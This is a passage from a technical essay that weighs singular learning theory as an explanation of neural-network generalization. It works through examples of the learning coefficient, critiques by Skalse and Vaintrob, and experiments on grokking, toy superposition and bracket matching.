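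Wang and Murfet say, more carefully, that λ determines which *algorithm* the posterior favours among those with equal loss. This choice can matter because two algorithms might give the same outputs on every input in the data distribution but differ on inputs outside it. λ can also affect which of two functions the posterior favours when one has a slightly higher loss but a lower λ, depending on the amount of data.

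### Whether the missing premise makes the theory unnecessary

Skalse thinks we could repair the theory's explanation by assuming that the parameter-function map favours simple functions and that regions with low λ typically compute simple functions. Skalse considers both assumptions likely to be true of networks, but says that once we make them, "the machinery of SLT is no longer needed". The next section examines the evidence on λ.

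That is correct if the assumption about the map is justified. If simple functions have much more coarse volume than complicated ones, training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, and the target is simple, then the learner will probably do well. Valle Pérez, Buzaglo, Berchenko and their colleagues proved guarantees that work this way, and none of them contains λ.

Now suppose we know only that low λ goes with simple functions. We then can't use the volume guarantees, because a region can have a low λ and very little volume, like the squeezed valley in the section on the learning coefficient. We would need Watanabe's theorem to get from λ to prediction error. Skalse conflates this assumption with the one about the map, but only the one about the map lets us do without the theory.

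λ also carries some information that a single coarse volume doesn't. Take u³ + v·x⁴ again, with the constant 1 as the target and 10,000 examples. These set a tolerance of about 1/10,000 on the loss, or 0.01 on each coefficient. With parameters between −2 and 2, the settings within that tolerance have a total mass of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, or e^(−11.7). Dividing 11.7 by 10,000, as a PAC-Bayes bound essentially does, gives 0.0012 per example. Watanabe's formula gives λ/n = 0.0001, less than a tenth as much. The larger figure is an average over all 10,000 examples, including the early ones on which the learner did badly, and the smaller one is the expected excess on the next example.

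The average is enough to explain why a network does far better than chance. To predict how quickly the error falls as the data grow, we need the rate at which volume shrinks with the tolerance. λ is that rate in the limit, but that doesn't show that it describes the rate at the sample sizes people use.

Skalse's preferred explanation has a similar gap, because the coding bound on P(f) is no more specific to neural networks than Watanabe's theorems are. The commenter who raised this problem, though, credited singular learning theory with a way to estimate the size of a function's region. The volume account does better on this question mainly because people have measured P(f) in small networks and found a bias towards simple functions. When pressed on why such a bias should suit real problems, Skalse said this was an assumption about the world, which mathematics couldn't establish.

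Skalse does expect the theory to be useful for other questions, such as why networks sometimes change abruptly during training, or begin to generalize long after they have fit the training data. Studying the map doesn't offer an obvious way to answer these questions. Murfet likewise said that the theory's value, at least for now, lay in understanding such transitions and the structures that emerge in networks, and that this might eventually help explain generalization.

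## Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function in neural networks

Skalse and Carroll both expected low λ to go with simple functions in neural networks, but neither gave a proof. Carroll's example, in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, was a small network where the posterior gave more probability to a solution that used one neuron than to one that used two. Exact calculations mostly support their expectation for functions within a single small network, but the correlation is often weak, and it can fail across different networks or different settings of the same network.

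### Symmetries that only some functions have

In the interview with Filan, Murfet called symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU weights "boring generic symmetries". They lower λ for every function alike, so λ can track simplicity only if simple functions have some freedom in their weights that complicated ones lack.

Hoogland's example of such freedom was a corner that can slide along a straight line. We can calculate its effect on λ in a model that draws a line with at most one corner:

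f(x) = s·x + a·ReLU(x − b), for x between 0 and 1.

Here s is the slope before the corner, b is the corner's position and a is the change in slope. Let b range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the target has its corner at b = 0.5 and a = 1, every small change to the three parameters changes the function. The squared-error loss behaves like a sum of three squares, so λ = 3/2. If the target is the straight line x, s must be 1 and a must be 0, but b can take any value. The loss then behaves like a sum of two squares, so λ = 1.

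We can add the generic rescaling symmetry by giving the neuron an incoming weight w, so that it computes a·ReLU(wx − b). The model now has four parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 2. With w near 1, the symmetry lowers λ to 3/2 for the bent target. For the straight-line target, the corner can also slide, which lowers λ further to 1.

If b can go above 1, the neuron can stay off for every input. Then a can also take any value, only s matters, and λ drops to 1/2, which is lower than for a corner with no bend.

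Networks with smooth activations can have spare neurons, though they have no sliding corners. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on the learning coefficient λ for networks with one hidden layer. For tanh networks with one input, the bounds agree with exact values Miki Aoyagi found earlier.

Take a tanh network with four hidden neurons, one input, one output and no bias terms, which makes eight weights. If the target needs all four neurons, λ = 4, as in a regular model. If it needs only three, λ = 3.25. The six weights of three neurons contribute 3. The fourth neuron can duplicate one of the others and share its outgoing weight. If the incoming weights of the two copies then drift apart by a small amount s, they can compensate for each other so that the output changes only by about s². The loss then rises by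 about s⁴, which adds 1/4 to λ, just as it did for the loss w⁴. (A spare neuron that is simply switched off, with an outgoing weight of zero, would add 1/2.)

Kurumadani's formula gives a λ of 2.5 for targets that need two neurons, about 1.67 for targets that need one, and 1 for targets that need none. So λ rises with the number of neurons that the target needs, but it doesn't depend on how precisely their weights must be specified. For example, tanh(x) and tanh(7.391x) have the same λ, although the second takes more digits to describe.

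### Products of matrices

A linear network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs computes y = UVx, where U and V are 4×4 matrices. It can express any 4×4 matrix, and a natural measure of that matrix's complexity is its rank, the number of independent directions in its output. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived λ for all such networks in 2005. When every layer has four units and the target has rank r, their formula simplifies to

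λ = (4 + r)(12 − r)/8, plus 1/8 when r is odd.

| Rank of the target | Numbers needed to specify a matrix of that rank | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |

The network has 32 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 16. A 16-dimensional symmetry lowers this to 8 whatever the target is, because we can multiply U by any invertible matrix and V by its inverse without changing the product. Only the further drop, from 8 to 6, distinguishes simple targets from complicated ones.

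λ orders the targets correctly by rank, apart from the tie between ranks 3 and 4, but the differences are small. A network with a single hidden unit, which can express only matrices of rank 0 or 1, has λ = 3.5 for a rank-1 target, while the larger network has λ = 7. By Watanabe's formula, the larger network's expected error is about 6/n when the target is the zero matrix and 8/n when it has full rank, so its error on the simplest function is three-quarters of its error on the most complicated one.

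The penalty also depends on the true rank, so a statistician would need to know that rank before using λ to choose one, as *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out.

The value 6 for the zero matrix is the lowest local coefficient among all the settings that compute it. It occurs, for instance, where two hidden units have zero incoming weights and the other two have zero outgoing weights. Errors in the two pairs can then partly cancel, and the loss behaves like a sum of 12 squares. If all of U is zero and V is invertible, no errors cancel, so the loss is a sum of 16 squares and the local coefficient is 8, the same as for a full-rank target. A network can therefore compute the simplest function at a setting whose local coefficient is as high as that of the most complicated function.

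Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give a similar example with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and a rank-1 target. The local coefficient is 7 at one optimal parameter setting and 10.5 at another. Skalse had called it a type error to say a function has a low λ, because λ depends on the architecture. The local coefficient also depends on the parameter setting.

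Some evidence also suggests that only part of this geometry shows up during ordinary training. *Dead Directions* (2026) measured the coefficient for one direction as a linear network's weights approached a degenerate optimum along a controlled path, and found 0.253, close to the theoretical value of 0.25. The same kind of measurement along an ordinary training path recovered the target's rank but not these finer values.

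### What a low local coefficient guarantees

Watanabe's theorem about λ/n concerns Bayesian prediction. Muta and Imaizumi proved two results that connect the local coefficient to other measures of complexity without assuming a Bayesian learner.

At a minimum of the loss, the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is at most 2λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. This rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards. The proof uses a change of coordinates near the minimum that turns the loss into a sum of r squares plus a leftover term that is never negative. Removing the leftover term can only enlarge the set of nearly optimal settings, so it cannot raise the learning coefficient. The r squares alone have a coefficient of r/2, so λ is at least r/2.

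The Hessian's rank can be much smaller than 2λ. In the matrix example, the loss has no curvature in any direction at U = V = 0, so the rank is 0, while 2λ is 12. The difference comes from directions in which the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance from that point.

The other result concerns covering numbers. To cover a set of functions at scale τ, we choose a finite list such that every function in the set is within τ of one on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and a short list makes it hard for training loss and population loss to differ by much. Muta and Imaizumi considered all settings within a small distance δ of an optimal setting w₀, and the loss of each setting as a function of the data point. They showed that the covering number of these functions is at most

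(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w₀)),

where L is a constant, ρ is proportional to δ², and τ must be larger than ρ. The number of parameters doesn't appear. It follows that, with high probability, the population loss of every setting in this neighbourhood exceeds its training loss by at most

96·√(2λ(w₀)·L·B/n)

plus two smaller terms, where B is the largest loss on any example.

This bound is too weak to explain how well real networks perform. Even with λ = 6 and both constants equal to 1, the main term falls below 0.1 only after about 11 million examples. The proof uses the Hessian rank, which counts curved directions, until the last step, where it replaces the rank with 2λ. The rank is never larger than 2λ, so keeping it would give a bound at least as good. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that λ explains generalization better than the rank does.

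The covering bound needs three assumptions. The first is realizability, which means the model can reach the lowest loss any function could reach. The second is that the loss is analytic. The third is that the gradients on individual examples do not vary in directions where the population loss is flat, which holds for the usual log loss under realizability. The guarantee applies to a trained network only if training ends within δ of a global minimum of the population loss, which Muta and Imaizumi assume rather than prove.

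They also tested the Hessian bound numerically on small networks that compute the zero function. With GELU activations, the number of large eigenvalues of the Hessian stayed roughly below twice the estimated λ. With ReLU, which isn't analytic, the results didn't clearly support the bound. Neither theorem is about simplicity. Nobody has proved that simple functions have low λ in deep nonlinear networks in general, or that training tends to end where λ is low.

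### Measurements during grokking

For most trained networks λ is too hard to calculate, so researchers estimate it with a method that Lau and colleagues developed. A sampler starts at the trained weights and changes them by noisy gradient descent, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a number k that sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. For example, if the loss is w² and the sampler visits w with a probability proportional to exp(−k·w²), the average loss is 1/(2k). Multiplying by k gives 1/2, the correct λ.

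The most suggestive measurements come from grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. The usual task is modular addition, adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after division by p. If memorizing requires a more complicated function than adding does, and λ increases with complexity, then λ should fall when the network starts to generalize.

Cullen and colleagues observed this in networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, with p = 53. Their estimate of λ, computed from training data alone and averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall. A standard measure of total curvature rose and fell with λ at first, but it began to rise again after the networks had generalized, while λ kept falling.

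Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorizing region to a generalizing region with a lower λ. But their formulas give the generalizing region a higher λ. For a memorizing network whose hidden features stay frozen, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, where K is the number of hidden neurons. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the range is about 2,800 to 27,100. For the generalizing network, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 80,900.

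The two formulas aren't really comparable, because freezing the hidden features leaves out two-thirds of the weights. The larger figure is also correct only if every neuron contributes something distinct, and it would shrink in proportion if fewer did. With about 340 distinct neurons, it would equal the top of the memorizing range. Still, the theory Cullen and colleagues present doesn't predict the fall they measured.

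Cullen and colleagues also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width eventually generalized. All of these networks learned modular addition, and a program for that rule is equally short whichever network learns it. So the final λ can't measure the rule's simplicity consistently across architectures. The researchers conclude that a wide network doesn't just contain a small network's solution plus some idle neurons.

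The estimates themselves varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so only comparisons at fixed settings mean much. (The next section covers doubts about what the estimators measure.)

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, had already used the method of Lau and colleagues on this task at a hackathon. Cullen and colleagues describe those results as similar to their own. One reader of the earlier work couldn't tell from λ at the first few checkpoints when the network had started to generalize. Test loss rose and then dropped sharply, while λ climbed, possibly because training loss was falling. This objection is weaker against Cullen and colleagues' experiment, where λ fell after training accuracy had levelled off, although training loss can keep changing after accuracy stops.

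Another reader asked how many of the degenerate directions came from neurons that almost never switch on. In the one-corner model, such a neuron lowered λ from 3/2 to 1/2. During grokking, λ may fall because the network finds a simpler rule, because neurons left over from memorizing stop switching on, or both. The average curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Changing the coefficient on purpose

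In these experiments λ changes along with many other things. Wang and Murfet tried to change λ itself to see whether training then found a different solution.

They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly: Nested, which accepts only correctly nested strings, and Equal-Count, which accepts any string with equal numbers of the two brackets. Only Nested classifies the omitted strings correctly, so accuracy on them shows which rule a network has learned. Across 100 networks trained on the original data, this accuracy averaged 0.310, and most networks had learned something close to Equal-Count.

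When losses are equal, the posterior eventually puts more probability on the solution with the lower λ, so Wang and Murfet estimated how giving extra weight to each training string would change λ at each solution. Strings that raised λ at Nested tended to be "almost nested", correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Strings that raised λ at Equal-Count tended to be "almost equal", with two extra brackets of one kind and closing brackets outnumbering opening ones for more of the string. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the data gives no direct evidence for either rule.

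They generated more strings of each type and trained 100 new networks on each enlarged dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as planned. The new data substantially raised the estimated λ of networks from the original experiment that had learned Nested, and barely changed it for those that had learned Equal-Count. After retraining, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count.

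The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise λ at Equal-Count. They shifted the outcome in the intended direction, but the estimated λ fell for both kinds of network, and fell further for those that had learned Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which is exact only for infinitesimal changes to the data, may have failed for a change this large.

This is the best evidence so far that λ can help predict which solution training finds, but it also shows that λ differs from simplicity. The shortest program for each rule doesn't depend on the training strings, and the architecture stayed the same. Yet λ at Nested rose, and networks stopped learning Nested. If λ influenced which rule they learned, it did so as a property of the rule, the network and the data together.

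We also can't be sure that λ caused the shift. The added strings change the gradients throughout training. They also rule out functions close to Nested that get those strings wrong, which reduces the volume of acceptable settings around Nested at a fixed tolerance, so the volume account could also explain the shift. A useful control would be to add equally unusual strings that leave the gap in λ unchanged and check whether the networks' choices stay the same.

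### What a correlation would establish

If researchers found that simple functions reliably have lower λ within a given architecture, they could estimate λ from training data and use it as a rough indicator of how complicated a network's solution is. Watanabe's theorem would also imply that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner predicts better when the target is simple.

A correlation between simplicity and low λ wouldn't show that networks find simple functions because of their low λ, since unused parts of a network can lower λ and increase coarse volume at the same time. In the one-corner model, if the function is a straight line, the corner can slide without changing it. This reduces λ from 3/2 to 1 and also puts more of parameter space within any small fixed tolerance of the straight line than of the bent function. Both explanations therefore predict the correlation.

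To tell them apart, we need a case where λ and coarse volume disagree. We can make one by changing the prior in the one-corner model so that the corner's position b is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.001, cut off at 0.1 and 0.9. The prior is still positive everywhere in that range, so λ is still 1 for the straight line and 3/2 for the function that bends at 0.5. But moving the corner by 0.001 changes the bent function's output by at most 0.001. Unless the tolerance is small enough to exclude changes of that size, the corner's position hardly matters for either function, and both take up about the same volume.

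With n examples, the tolerance on the squared error is about 1/n, so a shift of 0.001 starts to matter at around a million examples. With fewer, a Bayesian learner barely favors the straight line over this bent function, even though their learning coefficients differ by a third.

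## Which terms decide the posterior at finite amounts of data

In the one-corner model with the tight prior, λ started to matter only at around a million examples. Critics of singular learning theory suspect that real networks, too, are usually trained on too little data for λ to have much influence. According to *My impression of singular learning theory*, the idea that the parameter-function map is degenerate and favours simple functions goes back to the 1990s. The theory adds that singular points dominate as n goes to infinity, because volume clusters around them as the band of acceptable losses narrows.

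### When the lower coefficient overtakes

The constant in the free energy formula includes −log c, which reflects how much volume a region has to start with. Unlike λ log n, this term doesn't grow with n, but it can be very large.

Suppose regions A and B fit the data equally well. A's λ is lower by 3, but its volume is smaller by a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. Ignoring multiplicities, A has the lower free energy once 3 log n exceeds 20, which happens at n = e^(20/3), or about 790 examples.

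Now suppose A's λ is lower than B's by 50 and its log volume is smaller by 1,000 nats. A's advantage in λ is much larger than before, but A overtakes B only at n = e^20, or about 5 × 10⁸. With 50,000 examples, log n is 10.8 and the difference in λ contributes 541 nats, so the posterior still favours B, the region with the higher learning coefficient, by a factor of e^459.

The crossover depends only on the volume gap divided by the λ gap. It stays at the same number of examples if both gaps grow in proportion to the size of the network, but grows exponentially with the volume gap if the λ gap stays fixed. For instance, with a volume gap of 0.1 nats per parameter and a λ gap of 3, the crossover is at about 790 examples for 200 parameters, 3 × 10¹⁴ for 1,000, and 10¹⁴⁵ for 10,000.

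### Two crossing valleys

Highly singular points, where valleys of low loss cross, eventually dominate the posterior, so some people hope to understand a network by examining a few of them. Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that this dominance requires an analytic loss and unlimited data. The counterexample has two parameters and two valleys that cross at the origin. A random walk through the low-loss settings visits the origin more often than any other single point, but it spends most of its time elsewhere.

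The loss min(w₁², w₂²), the squared distance to the nearer axis, behaves this way. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the settings with loss below a small tolerance t form two thin strips along the axes. About 10 percent of these settings have both parameters within 0.1 of zero, and this share stays the same as t shrinks.

The loss w₁²w₂² is analytic, and its low-loss settings gather at the crossing, but slowly, because λ is the same all along the valleys and only the multiplicity is higher at the crossing. By the formula for V(t), the central square holds 42 percent of the low-loss volume at t = 10⁻⁶ and 69 percent at t = 10⁻¹². Its share reaches 90 percent at about t = 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to roughly 10³⁹ examples.

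Skalse explains the difference by noting that an analytic approximation to the non-analytic loss is flatter around the crossing, which creates a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Networks with ReLU activations have non-analytic losses, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. Skalse doesn't think ReLU alone is a serious problem, since analytic functions can approximate it, but thinks it may become one when combined with the limit of infinite data.

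### Singularities that are only approximate

Dmitry Vaintrob developed the critique furthest in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025). He accepts that the theory is right for any fixed network and data distribution once n is large enough. But he objects that real losses are rarely exactly singular, and that networks have so many parameters that n may never get that large in practice.

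Adding 10⁻⁶·w² to the loss w⁴ raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2, the value for a regular model, and the same would happen however small the coefficient was. Almost any small change to a loss removes its singularities, except those that come from exact symmetries of the architecture. Vaintrob considers the effect of these symmetries small compared with the degeneracy that people measure.

Small changes of this kind are common. A network that approximates a polynomial with S-shaped functions never matches it exactly, and even rounding errors in the arithmetic count as such changes. A real target would almost never need exactly three of a tanh network's four hidden neurons, the case that lowered λ from 4 to 3.25 in the previous section.

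The approximate singularity can still describe the posterior better at finite amounts of data. In w⁴ + 10⁻⁶·w², the quadratic term is larger than the quartic term only where w² is below 10⁻⁶ and the loss is below about 10⁻¹². So for roughly the first trillion examples, the volume shrinks as though λ were 1/4. Likewise, if the fourth tanh neuron changes the output by only 0.001, it changes the squared error by a millionth and should hardly matter before about a million examples.

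Vaintrob accepts that an idealized singular loss may describe a real one well in some range of n. It does so in these two examples because a wide gap separates large effects from small ones, but Vaintrob doubts that large networks have such gaps. Without a gap, the mathematics guarantees the prediction only when n is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob concedes that this is a worst case, and that approximations with terrible worst cases often work well in practice.

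Vaintrob had been more optimistic in 2023. In the discussion under Skalse's essay, Vaintrob expressed the intuition that realistic networks have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements.

### What an estimator measures at a finite scale

The sampling method for estimating λ also works at a particular scale, set by the number k that controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. In physics terms, 1/k is the temperature. Researchers often set k to n/log n, which is about 4,600 for 50,000 examples.

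To see what this measures, let F(k) be minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w)·exp(−k·L(w)), with L measured from its minimum. Differentiating F with respect to k gives the average loss that the sampler sees. Multiplying by k gives the estimate:

λ̂(k) = dF / d(log k).

The estimate λ̂ is the slope of the free energy at one temperature, while λ is the limit of that slope as the temperature goes to zero. For the loss w⁴ + 10⁻⁶·w², even a perfect sampler at k = 4,600 gives an estimate of almost exactly 0.25, although λ is 0.5.

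The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose a parameter w ranges from −1 to 1 and affects the loss by only 10⁻⁸·w². This direction is regular and contributes 1/2 to λ. But at k = 10,000 the loss term is too small to constrain w, so the sampler covers the whole range almost uniformly and the direction contributes only about 0.00003 to the estimate λ̂. A million such directions add 500,000 to λ but only about 33 to λ̂. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that the network is near a singularity, since a regular model with many parameters that barely affect the loss also gives one.

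The estimate λ̂ may still be more useful than λ itself. If we ignore noise in the training loss, one more example raises the free energy by about λ̂(n)/n, and this increase determines the expected error of Bayesian prediction. Vaintrob therefore treats λ̂ at the matching scale as the relevant quantity for generalization, and objects only to calling it the learning coefficient.

For the same reason, Vaintrob admires much of the experimental work that people label singular learning theory, including Timaeus's results on how a trained network responds to changes in its training distribution. Vaintrob thinks these experiments measure thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy and heat capacity, and would make sense even if no singularity explained the results.

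A single estimate contains no information about the coarse volume, because the constant disappears when we differentiate. We could recover it by estimating λ̂ at many temperatures and adding up the slopes, which gives the free energy itself:

F(n) = ∫₀ⁿ λ̂(k)/k dk.

This holds when the sampler explores the whole prior. In practice, the sampler is kept near one trained setting of the parameters, so the sum would give the free energy of that neighbourhood only.

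### Networks with effects of every size

Vaintrob's 2025 essay gives two cases where an expansion around a singularity seems to fail. One is a wide network with one hidden layer that learns modular addition with a squared-error loss. Physicists have analysed this case with mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. In their solution, each neuron's input weights behave like an independent draw from the same fixed distribution. No individual neuron has to be right, because with enough neurons the random deviations average out and the total is close to the correct answer.

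To first order, the free energy is then the number of neurons multiplied by a contribution per neuron. This contribution is an integral over the distribution of weights and in general isn't rational, although λ always is. An estimate of λ at a finite temperature needn't be rational either, so this difference alone doesn't refute anything. More importantly, the leading term comes from the spread of the weights over the whole distribution, not from the neighbourhood of any singular point. Experiments that approximate Bayesian learning with noisy gradient descent agree with the mean-field predictions, which in an idealized version hold until n is exponential in the number of neurons.

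This is good evidence that singularities needn't control the posterior even in a network that generalizes. But it comes from one task and a shallow network, and Vaintrob notes that mean-field theory is an approximation.

In the other case, which Vaintrob considers particularly damaging, a model learns a large matrix as a product of two others, as in the linear networks of the previous section. LoRA adapts language models in a similar way, by training a pair of thin matrices instead of a full one. The free energy depends only on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The prediction based on a lower rank holds only if some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one.

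The singular values of weight matrices in trained networks have no natural cutoff below which they can be treated as zero. Most of them roughly follow a power law, in which the ith value is proportional to i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4 and the largest value is 1, the 500th is 0.083, the 501st is less than 0.1 percent smaller, and the 1,000th is still 0.063.

Vaintrob reports that drawing the line anyway gives the wrong answer at any n. The idealized matrix doesn't even reproduce how fast the free energy grows with the amount of data. The essay leaves out most of the calculation, so this is weaker evidence than the mean-field result. Vaintrob also says the conclusion could be wrong for real networks, because the singular values that don't follow the power law may matter most, or because matrix factorization may be a poor model of how networks learn.

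### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob later looked for a case that favours the theory, where the loss is exactly singular and λ is known. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a tanh network with one input, 128 hidden neurons, no bias terms and 256 weights in total. The network has to learn the function that is zero everywhere.

We can write the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard series in which each polynomial has more wiggles than the last. The loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. For a tanh network, the coefficients shrink very quickly, so if n isn't large, the more wiggly components are too small to affect the posterior. The number of components that matter grows only as (log n)². Vaintrob therefore predicted that λ̂ would also grow as (log n)², and the free energy as (log n)³, until λ̂ levels off at the true λ. A sampling experiment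 agreed with the predicted growth, although Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable.

Vaintrob took the true λ to be 64 and concluded that λ̂ could reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. But 64 was wrong, as Watanabe and Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, both pointed out. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact value for a network with H hidden neurons:

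λ = (H + h² + h) / (4h + 2),

where h is the square root of H, rounded down. For 128 neurons, h is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. The value 64 is correct for a different learner, one that freezes the hidden neurons at random weights and trains only the 128 output weights.

Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the main problem remained. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on the network's width. The squared coefficients fall approximately as e^(−π√k), where k is the order of the polynomial, and only odd orders occur. If each component that matters adds at most 1/2 to λ̂, then λ̂ is at most about (log n)²/(4π²). It could reach 5.65 at about three million examples, but could reach 64 only at about 7 × 10²¹. With 10,000 hidden neurons, λ is 50, which λ̂ could reach only at about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples. Omitted constant factors could change each of these sample sizes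 by a few powers of ten. The objection is therefore much weaker for Vaintrob's own network than stated in the essay, but it still applies to wide networks.

Gerraty replied that the argument doesn't apply to every wide network, because λ doesn't always grow with width. λ is independent of width in certain two-layer linear networks, even with a softmax (which turns outputs into probabilities) added at the end, and in some ReLU networks. For these networks, the argument gives a minimum amount of data that doesn't grow with width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. Gerraty's examples remove one reason to expect an exponential data requirement, but they don't show that a modest amount of data is enough.

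Watanabe, by contrast, concludes from the same kind of network that singularities remain essential in wide networks. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, the expected error is about 500,000/n when the hidden neurons are frozen and at most about 13,737/n when they are trained, even though training them doubles the number of adjustable weights.

These figures assume that n is much larger than the width. In Watanabe's derivation for the frozen network, each independent direction in the output weights has a strength ν and contributes to the error in proportion to ν/(nν + 1), which is close to 1/n only when n is well above 1/ν. With less data, the weak directions contribute almost nothing, like the wiggly components in Vaintrob's example. The frozen network's error at ordinary sample sizes may therefore be far below 500,000/n, and the advantage of training the hidden neurons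 could be smaller than these figures suggest.

### Whether the limit arrives in time

Murfet and a critic argued over the general question in an online discussion in 2026. Like Skalse, the critic found it odd to explain good predictions from little data with a theory of the limit of infinite data. The critic also doubted that the parameters computing a given function form a small region around any one setting, especially in overparameterized networks. If those parameters are spread widely, the geometry near one setting is a poor guide to the function's total share of the posterior. The critic later softened this objection for networks with mean-field scaling, where a large ball around one setting might hold a decent part of that share.

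Murfet denied that the theory is about an infinite limit. The population loss is an average, and every branch of statistics uses such idealizations. Most of the difficult mathematics concerns how that average differs from the training loss on a finite sample. Murfet granted that the formula becomes more accurate as n grows, and that at any particular n the supposedly smaller terms might be the larger ones. But physicists and statisticians use expansions with this weakness routinely and with great success, and Watanabe's textbooks contain examples where the effects appear at moderate n. Murfet concluded that determining when the formula is valid requires experiments as well as theory.

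The critic answered that one can also estimate the smaller terms or work out special cases exactly. The critic then predicted that, in most reasonable cases, networks already favor the simpler function and generalize correctly at a meaningfully smaller n than the n at which λ log n begins to outweigh the other terms. The critic held this view strongly for extremely wide networks, fairly strongly for mildly overparameterized ones, and only weakly in general.

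The critic prefers a version of Bayesian learning in which the learner accepts any parameters whose outputs are within a fixed distance of the training labels, and the loss counts mistakes. The accepted parameters fill a region with positive volume. As the tolerance t goes to zero, V(t) stops shrinking at that volume, so the exponent is 0 for every function that the network can compute this way, and only the constant distinguishes them. This loss isn't analytic, so Watanabe's theorems don't cover it, but Valle Pérez and colleagues define the function prior in essentially this setting.

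The clearest experimental support for Murfet's side comes from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network that compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct them. In each example, only one of the six numbers is nonzero. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in its characteristic solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. One solution is a pentagon that leaves out the sixth input, and another is a hexagon that includes all six.

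| Solution | Local learning coefficient | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fits better but has the higher coefficient, so the posterior should prefer the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when there are more. By the free energy formula, the change should come at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each n and found that it came between 600 and 700. They caution against giving much weight to the agreement below 400 examples, where they could no longer classify the samples reliably and had less reason to trust the formula.

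This match is impressive, but it tests an easier case than the one in dispute. The pentagon and the hexagon have different losses, and the hexagon's advantage from its better fit grows in proportion to n. An error of one nat in the constant would therefore move the predicted change by roughly a hundred examples. If the two solutions had equal losses and the same difference of 1.5 in λ, an error of one nat would multiply or divide the crossover by almost 2, and an error of 20 nats would change it by a factor of about 600,000. The hexagon also pins down three more parameters than the pentagon, which at one half per parameter accounts for the whole difference in λ, so the experiment didn't test any of the more exotic singularities.

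The network also has only 18 parameters. Watanabe's linear networks, where estimates of λ from 500 examples came close to the theoretical values, had 36 and 72. Vaintrob says the critique does not apply to models with around 20 parameters or to symmetric tasks on linear networks, so both sides can accept these results. All these networks had several times as many examples as parameters, but the puzzle is why networks with more parameters than examples generalize.

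λ was hard to estimate even in the toy model. For the most singular polygons, the sampler returned negative values, which are impossible for λ, unless Chen and colleagues tuned it further. They found that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need an overparameterized network with two solutions that fit the training data equally well but generalize differently. They would measure λ̂ for both across a wide range of temperatures, then check whether the posterior favors one solution at the actual n because of the slope at fine scales or because of volume already present at coarse scales. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment comes closest, but they estimated only λ.

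## Whether gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume

Both explanations of generalization require gradient descent to behave at least roughly like sampling from the posterior, because the PAC-Bayes bound and Watanabe's λ/n describe Bayesian learners, not networks trained by gradient descent.

For the volume account, it is enough if training finds each function about as often as it would turn up among randomly sampled parameters that get the training labels right. Singular learning theory needs training to follow the posterior at a finer scale, because λ describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. So an experiment that counts functions at a coarse tolerance can support the volume account without providing much evidence about λ.

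There is some theoretical reason to expect SGD to resemble sampling from the posterior. A particle that moves downhill while random noise pushes it around follows the Langevin equation, and in the long run it visits each parameter setting in proportion to its posterior probability. SGD looks similar because its gradient estimates are noisy. But the match described in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) depends on the noise having the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around nearby. SGD may therefore sample the area around one optimum decently, but this doesn't determine which optimum it reaches.

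### How often training finds each function

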